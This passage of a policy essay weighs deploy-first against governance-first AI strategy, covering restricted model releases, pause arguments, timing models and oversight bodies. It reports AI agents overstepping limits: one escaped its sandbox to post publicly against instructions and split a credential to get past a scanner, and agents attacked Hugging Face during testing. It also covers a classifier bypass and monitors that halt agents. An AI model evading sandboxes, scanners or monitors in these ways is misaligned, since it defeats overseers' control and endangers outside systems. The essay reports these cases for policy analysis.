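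Supporters of a governance-first strategy stress one half of the dilemma, that waiting for evidence may mean acting too late, while supporters of a capability-first strategy stress the other, that early rules will aim at the wrong dangers. Amodei makes both arguments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, and planned to use that evidence to design stricter rules. He now wants those stricter rules, but worries that governments are at least a year behind the technology. Requiring disclosure first and adding stricter rules later works only if legislators can act after they see a danger and before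 it is out of control.

Collingridge advised people who must decide in ignorance to choose options that they can reverse and correct, advice that is neither governance-first nor capability-first. By that standard, a release is a good experiment if the developer can withdraw it.

### The case for deploying first

OpenAI at first released its models slowly. In February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It published larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy of the full-size model.

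OpenAI now describes its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it published GPT-2 in steps and shared the lessons of each. He seems to be right about the method, but OpenAI's default when there is little evidence either way has changed. In 2019, it held the larger models back until it had looked for misuse.

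OpenAI says that deploying early gives users the benefits sooner and society time to adapt, in addition to providing lessons for the next model. A school, for example, can't redesign its exams around a chatbot that its teachers have never seen. But OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

A broader version of the argument is "permissionless innovation", the title of a 2014 book by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should first have to show serious harm. Regulators can't foresee most good uses of an invention, and nobody notices the products that a ban prevented. The usual example is the commercial internet, which companies built in the 1990s without asking permission for each website. The approach suits harms that courts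 can compensate afterwards, but it offers little protection against harms too large for any company to pay for.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new tool, however fast it improves. They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands, with resilience, which means strengthening society so it can absorb harm and recover.

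They object to nonproliferation partly because the cost of matching any given model keeps falling, so governments would have to keep tightening their controls. They also think that relying on a few closed models creates a single point of failure. And a model often lacks the information needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A phishing email looks much like ordinary business mail when the recipient is unknown, so an email filter is better placed than the model to stop it.

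Resilience depends on how quickly defenders can respond. A software company can sometimes release a fix within days, while a country needs months to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone. The argument is more convincing for computer security than for engineered diseases, and even in computer security it holds only if there are enough people to make the fixes.

### Faults that testing missed

Public use has exposed faults that developers' tests missed. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and users soon found that in long conversations it became hostile or declared its love for them. Microsoft had not expected people to talk to a search engine for so long. Ten days after the launch, the company limited each conversation to five exchanges.

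In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o so flattering that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger. The company began to withdraw the update within days. It later admitted that its standard tests and a small trial with users had looked good, and that it had no specific test for flattery. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and managers launched the update anyway. The company could therefore have investigated the problem before the public confirmed it.

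OpenAI's most detailed example comes from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company first tried it out in limited, monitored use by its own staff. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. One task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model's instructions were to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for posting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined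 them while its program was running.

OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

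OpenAI says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. That is fair, but the company learned all of this without releasing the model. Most supporters of governance-first could accept this kind of deployment, because OpenAI restricted use, watched closely and stopped when something went wrong.

OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen the model's method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The method was a faster way to train a toy model and harmed nobody, but a dangerous biological design would have been just as hard to take back.

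### When learning from deployment works

Deploying first is a good way to learn when people can see the harm, it starts small, the developer can reverse it, and the developer fixes the fault before building the next system. The table applies these conditions to two of the episodes above and to two harder cases. The scores are rough judgements.

| Case | Visible | Small at first | Reversible | Corrected before the next system |
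|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Yes, to staff | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Undetected faults in AI that builds its successor | No | Unknown | Less so with each generation | No |
| A dangerous skill in published weights | Often not | Not necessarily | No | Only in new models |

Public release can't reveal harm that happens before it. OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during testing, for example. A company that uses a model to write most of its code may also carry that model's subtle faults into its next model before any customer can notice them.

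Once a model's weights are public, its developer can apply what it learns only to later models. Criminals who get useful help from a model also have no reason to report that it failed to refuse them.

Rapid releases make correction harder. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and began replacing it with Mythos 5 on 9 June, 63 days later. By convention, people who find a flaw in someone else's software wait 90 days before publishing the details, so that the owner can fix it. Anthropic therefore had a stronger model in use before the 90 days had passed for flaws it reported on the first day. A developer can correct its own model in a few weeks, as OpenAI did, but the rest of the world may need much longer to adjust to the model's capabilities.

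### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented attempt to learn from use while containing the danger. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced access for eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and for more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

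The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

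Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted to develop safeguards for models of this class and test them on a less dangerous model. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from judging such a model too disruptive for the public to selling a safer version.

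Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. Requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. To release the model sooner, Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too broad, so biologists with legitimate questions also got the weaker model. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity classifiers.

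Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours seeking rewards for a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. None succeeded, although AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Within three days of the release, the US government learned of a narrower bypass. Amazon researchers had found it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

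The government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone on 12 June and restored them on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. If so, the bypass wasn't dangerous in itself, but thousands of hours of testing had still not prevented it. The withdrawal is also good evidence that the deployment of a hosted model can be reversed, since Anthropic cut off a product available to hundreds of millions of people on the day it received the order.

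### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Restricted access was supposed to give defenders time to repair their software, and some used it well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

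Volunteers who maintain open-source software had more trouble keeping up. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses repairing their own code moved much faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

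Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The number of patches is about 12% of the number of reports. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without that independent check.

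*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower count, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. In September, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the ledger listed 202 fixes and Anthropic's summary page 421. Over the next two months, the ledger's count rose by 15 and the summary page's by 208, so the ledger is probably a poor guide to how fast maintainers are working. Even the summary page's higher count leaves more than 4,400 reported flaws without a known patch.

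Claude also overstates how serious its findings are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. That service leaves the checking to maintainers, so its reports aren't comparable with those the security firms had confirmed, though VulnCheck treats the rejections as a reason to doubt the 94% confirmation rate.

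Open-source software is only part of the project. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws that Glasswing uncovered between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without any entry in the ledger. VulnCheck's figures are therefore not enough to conclude that the whole project failed, and Anthropic's survey doesn't show how many flaws its partners repaired.

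In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objects to this reliance on trust and complains that Anthropic won't release the details. Anthropic has a good reason, since publishing a flaw before it is patched would help attackers. As a partial substitute, its ledger gives a hash for each finding (a short code computed from the full description), so that anyone can later check that Anthropic didn't alter the description. The hash proves what the company had written down by a certain date, but not that the flaw was real or important.

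VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used only two of 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic. This could be because most of the flaws were of little use to attackers or because defenders fixed them first, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

The nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 gave well-staffed organisations a useful head start and Anthropic time to build its classifiers. But that was far too little time for open-source maintainers to clear the backlog.

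Anthropic also could not keep hacking skill scarce by restricting its own model, Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Sceptics had already pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a public model, matched it on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe had followed. This is some reassurance about releasing models at that level, but a few months without a catastrophe are little evidence that releasing stronger models would be safe.

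In October Anthropic made its restrictions on access to the most dangerous skills permanent, with three tiers for vetted security teams. In a test of 50 attack tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users, 46 for teams approved for defensive work and none for teams approved to carry out authorised attacks. This gives maintainers still working through the backlog more time than the first nine weeks did, as long as other developers put similar limits on models with the same skills.

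## Would slowing down be futile or harmful?

Some opponents of slowing down say a delay would achieve nothing. Others say it would make AI more dangerous, or cause more deaths than it prevented. Several of these objections are good reasons to reject a delay that is badly timed or that only one company observes, but much weaker reasons to reject every delay.

### What researchers could do with more time

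One objection to a pause is that safety researchers would waste it because they need stronger models to study. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, predicted that alignment research would enter a "winter" during a pause, in which researchers would come to treat plausible but false ideas as settled because they had no new evidence to disprove them. Belrose thought earlier work had already spread such ideas, for example that AIs would rigidly pursue a single fixed goal.

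Amodei makes a similar objection to the pause proposed in 2023, but he now wants the industry to slow down without stopping. One reason he gives is that AI began to advance much faster that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other is that a group of OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face, with some sacrificing themselves so that the group would succeed. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thinks researchers could now use the extra time well, and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight.

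This answers Belrose only if lessons from today's models still hold for later ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the danger. But Gan's model shows how unproductive the research would have to be for a pause to be useless.

Gan adds up the risk in each month to get a "cumulative hazard". A total of 1.386 corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe that the scenario assumes at full speed. If a laboratory pauses and then resumes the same path, each month of a short pause removes about

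mA − w

from the total. A is the hazard still ahead, m is roughly the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w is the danger of keeping the current model for another month. At the start of the takeoff period, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. With Gan's value for m, 0.086, each month removes about 0.117. The pause would break even if m were only 0.0017, so research would have to be about fifty times less productive than Gan assumes before the time was wasted.

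In the last two months of an 18-month takeoff, the result reverses, because the current model is already dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. In this scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the start. If the laboratory moves its capability research compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Starting much later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons also lose much of their value. If productivity triples over the takeoff and half of the knowledge fades, the best start is month 9, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

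A delay can help but still be too short. Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the risk below about 5% a month without making any milestone more than a year late. In Gan's model, no policy can do both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. That assumption is the AI Futures Project's judgement, so we can't learn from the model whether real research meets it.

There is some direct evidence that safety teams have lacked time. For example, OpenAI hurried its tests of GPT-4o, and Anthropic accepted overly broad classifiers for Fable 5. In both cases, staff knew what to do but needed more time to do it well. But both cases involved testing and safeguards. There is no comparable evidence that another year would be enough to learn how to ensure that a system much smarter than people reliably does what its developers intend.

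### Computing power that piles up

Another objection is that progress would jump when a pause ended. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, gives the example of a five-year ban on improving AI. Chips would keep getting better during the ban, so when it ended, developers could train models with far more compute than before. Researchers call this stored-up potential a hardware overhang. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains that a jump might be dangerous because developers would suddenly face a system much more powerful than any they had seen, whereas gradual progress lets them find and fix faults in fairly simple systems first.

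In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period finishes only about five months later than it otherwise would. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the laboratory resumes with four times as much compute and works twice as fast. By Gan's formula, it then finishes in about 11 months instead of 18. In the racing model, Gan also finds that a laboratory that slows down by cutting its research share from 50% of compute to 25% arrives only four months later.

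In Gan's model, catching up after a pause reduces the danger. Even if researchers learned nothing during a year's pause at the start, the chance of catastrophe would fall by almost 5 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend less time with its later, more dangerous models. But Gan assumes that a given advance is equally risky at any speed. People who worry about an overhang believe that a fast advance is riskier, because testers, regulators and the public have less time to react. They are probably right, but nobody knows how much riskier it is. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* therefore asks how much better it is to spread two years of progress over two years than to have no progress and then a sudden jump.

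Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no examples. This is weak evidence, since governments have rarely stopped a technology while its main ingredient kept getting cheaper. AI Impacts also doubts that developers would catch up completely, because progress depends on earlier progress. For example, a company that hasn't sold a better model has less money to build the next one.

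A regulator could also prevent the jump. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that has waited a year can repeat its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, so a limit on research compute after the pause would keep progress gradual. A regulator could also limit the supply of compute. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Developers could not quickly make up for a limit on construction. Meta's Hyperion data centre, for example, will take four to five years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

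The forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* complains that people often don't say whether they think an overhang makes a pause harmful or only less helpful than it looks. A 12-month pause may result in a net delay of only five months, which supports the milder claim. To show that the pause was harmful, critics would also need evidence that the faster progress afterwards added more danger than research during the pause had removed.

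### When only careful developers stop

Astral Codex Ten also sets out the objection that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. Unless governments could enforce it on everyone else, the pause would put those companies behind and achieve nothing. Similarly, if only the United States stopped, China could catch up.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) adds that developers might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. If a pause exempted national security, AI work might also shift from companies to the military, with less openness and more emphasis on destructive uses. But these risks depend on who orders the pause.

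| Kind of pause | When it ends | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | When a rival catches up | It may be too short to help |
| One government orders a stop | When that government lifts it | Work moves abroad or to the military, or the stop lasts too long |
| Many governments agree to a ban | When they agree to lift it | Some cheat, or the ban becomes permanent |

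Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and can't last forever. It also avoids handing the lead to someone less careful, as long as it ends before a rival catches up. A longer pause would have to include every developer that could take the lead.

### The deaths a delay would cost

People who want AI to advance quickly often say that delay will lead to deaths AI could have prevented. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen likens such deaths to murder. Supporters of slowing down can find this argument compelling too. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

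About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.73%, die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths. Lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.73 percentage points would save the same number of people on average, so a year's delay must reduce the risk by at least that much to break even for people now alive. Other assumptions give a lower break-even point.

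| Assumption | Break-even cut in risk for a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.73 points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| AI would give each person it saved 10 more years, and extinction would cost everyone 40 years | 0.18 points |
| AI would prevent every death, but losing future generations makes extinction ten times as bad | 0.07 points |

Slow clinical trials don't change these figures much. They would postpone the first cures, but pushing AI back a year could still delay each later cure by a year.

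Longer delays need much larger benefits to be worthwhile. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 9 percentage points to break even on the strictest assumption. That is a modest reduction for someone who thinks full-speed development carries a 75% risk of extinction. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, even perfect safety in 2040 would not justify the delay, and a one-year delay would have to remove about a seventh of the risk.

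The forum essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both answers are consistent with this arithmetic, since a one-year delay breaks even at 0.7 points and a ten-year delay at 7. The essay favours acceleration because it considers extinction from AI very unlikely and thinks delay would barely reduce the chance. It argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them and fixed the faults. These examples are good evidence about accidents that survivors can learn from, but not about an accident that kills everyone.

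The author also argues that future generations should not change the calculation, because an AI that wiped out humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so the loss would fall mainly on the eight billion people now alive. Readers who care whether the future belongs to humans, or who doubt that machines can have experiences, will not accept this argument.

One way to reduce the harm from delay would be to slow general-purpose AI and speed up specialised medical tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a comment on *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, its author replies that better medical AI is not enough, because cures depend on whole industries. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, since nobody had built the plants that liquefy helium for them. This is a fair objection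 to relying on medical AI alone, but it also suggests that delaying AI by a year might delay cures by less than a year, because other industries would keep developing in the meantime.

Customers would also lose some of the value of AI services. In Gan's scenario, some plans devote the first months entirely to safety research. Under the plan with the smallest loss, customers lose about 4% of the value over five years, but about half the value over the first two years.

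### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient, but so will the disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, and x is the chance that it kills everyone. Launching it raises average life expectancy if

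(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

When Bostrom allows a delay, the answers are much more cautious. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Delays are short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done. They are often short when it barely improves, because waiting achieves so little.

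Bostrom sets m₀, the yearly death rate, at a constant 2.5%, which gives people 40 more years to live on average. But only about 0.73% of people die in a year. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so far fewer people would die in the first years of a delay than his formula implies. With the lower rate, the same formula yields much longer recommended delays.

| Fall in risk per year | Risk if launched now | Bostrom's delay | Delay with a 0.73% death rate |
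|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | None | None |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 11.7 years |
| 50% | 5% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 20% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The figure of 11.7 years is somewhat too high because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. Still, any argument for haste based on the paper depends heavily on a simplification about when people die.

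Other changes to the model can favour either a later or an earlier launch. If people care less about the distant future, waiting usually becomes more attractive, because the risk of dying soon counts for more than extra centuries of life. An earlier launch becomes more attractive if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, or if the interests of the old, the sick and the poor get extra weight, since they have less to lose.

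In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. He assumes that progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, after which the gains shrink. He concludes that developers should reach that point quickly and then often pause for months or a few years before launching, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If they can also run safety tests, they should let the results determine when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance.

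A pause just before launch is close to what many supporters of a governance-first strategy want. Hurrying to reach that point is harder to defend, because the model includes danger from AI only at launch, whereas OpenAI's systems attacked other organisations while the company was still testing them.

Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object more to its ethics than to its formula. The paper considers only the length and quality of existing people's lives. In the forum discussion, Jan Kulveit replies that existing people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another commenter says that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000.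 He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom replies in the discussion that he does not fully endorse this ethical view but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. The paper says that its results do not, on their own, support any particular policy. That is a reasonable defence of studying the question, but it means the paper can't settle whether to hurry. Häggström's demand for consent is appealing, though people who would die during a delay have not consented to the delay either.

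Caring about future generations doesn't justify waiting forever to launch AI. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the danger that another catastrophe strikes first. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and safe AI would prevent them, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

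### Incumbents and concentrated power

Restrictions can protect the companies that are already ahead. If every developer had to pay $10 million for tests, a company that spends $10 billion on a model would hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million would lose half its money. Opponents of current AI bills make a similar objection when they call the bills regulatory capture. The usual reply is that the rules should apply only to the largest training runs, which start-ups can't afford anyway. A pause at the frontier can even weaken the leaders, since smaller rivals can keep improving until they reach the limit.

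Enforcement could also give governments too much power. Bostrom warns that the controls needed for a strict worldwide ban might push the future in a totalitarian direction, and that a ban meant to be brief might never end. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended within months, but the ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted for decades. An end date that governments must vote to extend would reduce these risks, as would limiting inspections to large data centres, which would leave most computer users alone.

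Restricting AI risks concentrating power in a regulator, but without restrictions the winner of a race might gain even more power. A slowdown is easier to defend if courts and legislatures can check the people who run it.

### Timing and design

Only two of these objections apply to every delay: that people die while they wait for cures, and that safety research may achieve too little to make up for the delay. Whether the others apply depends on who stops, when, and under what rules.

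One such objection is political. After Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in 2026 to halt the construction of data centres, Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that supporters of a pause misjudge the politics even if they are right about the risks. Bostrom describes several ways that calling for a pause could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If no catastrophe follows an ignored warning, later warnings may lose credibility. Calls for a slowdown have so far continued, even though developers ignored the 2023 letter and no catastrophe followed. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow down.

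Whether a rule helps can depend on its details. Gan tested four ways of slowing a laboratory under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Pause capability research and use its compute for safety | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
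| Set a ceiling on monthly risk | From a rise of 24 points to a fall of 74 |
| Let researchers use only older models for AI research | From a rise of 12 points to a fall of 36 |

The rules that move compute into safety research early lower the risk in all ten cases. A ceiling on risk or a lag on research models mostly slows the later stages, when each extra month is spent with a more dangerous model. If safety research achieves nothing, even the minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and the lag raises it by about 17. A regulator that is unsure how productive the research will be therefore has good reason to slow development early and require developers to spend much of the freed compute on safety.

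## Can oversight institutions be built in time?

A rule that slows AI development works only if somebody can enforce it. Governments and companies have set up several kinds of oversight since 2023, but early access to models usually goes to people who have no power to stop them. Bills now before Congress would close this gap, but if the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right, most of the bills' measures would take effect only after AI systems had taken over AI research.

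### What an oversight body needs

A body that could make a governance-first strategy work would need at least five things:

1. Access to models before and during their use inside the company, because an internal model can speed up research or attack outsiders before any customer sees it.
2. Staff who can test frontier models and recognise when a test is misleading.
3. A standard that specifies how much risk is too much.
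4. The power to stop training, internal use or release.
5. Independence from the company, in money as well as in law.

An evaluator who finds a dangerous fault but has no authority to delay a launch can only warn people about it. A regulator that has this authority but no standard for judging safety may block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Expert staff are also hard to keep, because the people best able to judge a frontier model can usually earn far more by building one.

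### European and state law

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest formal powers now in force. It became law in 2024 and requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The Act lets the European Commission evaluate these models, fine their developers and make them withdraw models from the European market. But the Commission can't stop an American company from training a model or using it in its own offices in California.

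The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, and the draft had no rules written for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations. The EU has since postponed a separate set of duties, which cover high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. It moved most of them from August 2026 to December 2027, largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

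California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Both require frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks. In June, Amodei noted this requirement and proposed adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation. Developers also send California summaries of the risks from internal use, so the state can learn about a danger before the public does. But the state learns only what the company writes, and the company chooses its own limits. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model.

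### Testing by the US government

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Trump administration, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would lead evaluations of the models before their public release.

In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for such sharing. Under it, officials may examine a company's strongest models for up to 30 days before public release. CGTN reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that technology companies had asked for 14. It also cites press reports that David Sacks called Trump to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. The call surprised White House staff, who thought Sacks supported the order.

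Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, but much less likely to be enough to discover an unfamiliar fault, correct it and test the model again. The period also starts shortly before public release, when a company may already have been using the model for weeks, as Anthropic had with Claude Mythos Preview.

Making the tests compulsory would not be enough on its own. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on CAISI's capacity. If developers submitted four models and CAISI could finish only two evaluations in time, developers could legally release the other two without completed evaluations.

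The government can sometimes stop a model without a published standard, as it did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but then the developer can't predict the order or easily dispute it.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, asks for four layers of control, which Mascellino describes. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

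This closely resembles how large companies oversee their accounts. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with published accounting rules, whereas under the Accord each company writes its own minimum standards, and may do so after choosing its auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

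Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The Accord also puts no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

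Those two reactions reflect different views of what the Accord is for. If the main danger is carelessness, four layers of checking could help a great deal. OpenAI's executives, for example, might have found it harder to dismiss warnings about monitoring if an auditor and a board committee had also received them. The checks would help less if the main danger is that every company is moving too fast, because a company could pass all four and still add to that danger.

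### What embedded evaluators have seen so far

Embedded evaluators come closest to meeting the need for early access. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit them, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. By 15 October, a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, had begun work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person METR team has company equipment and workspace.

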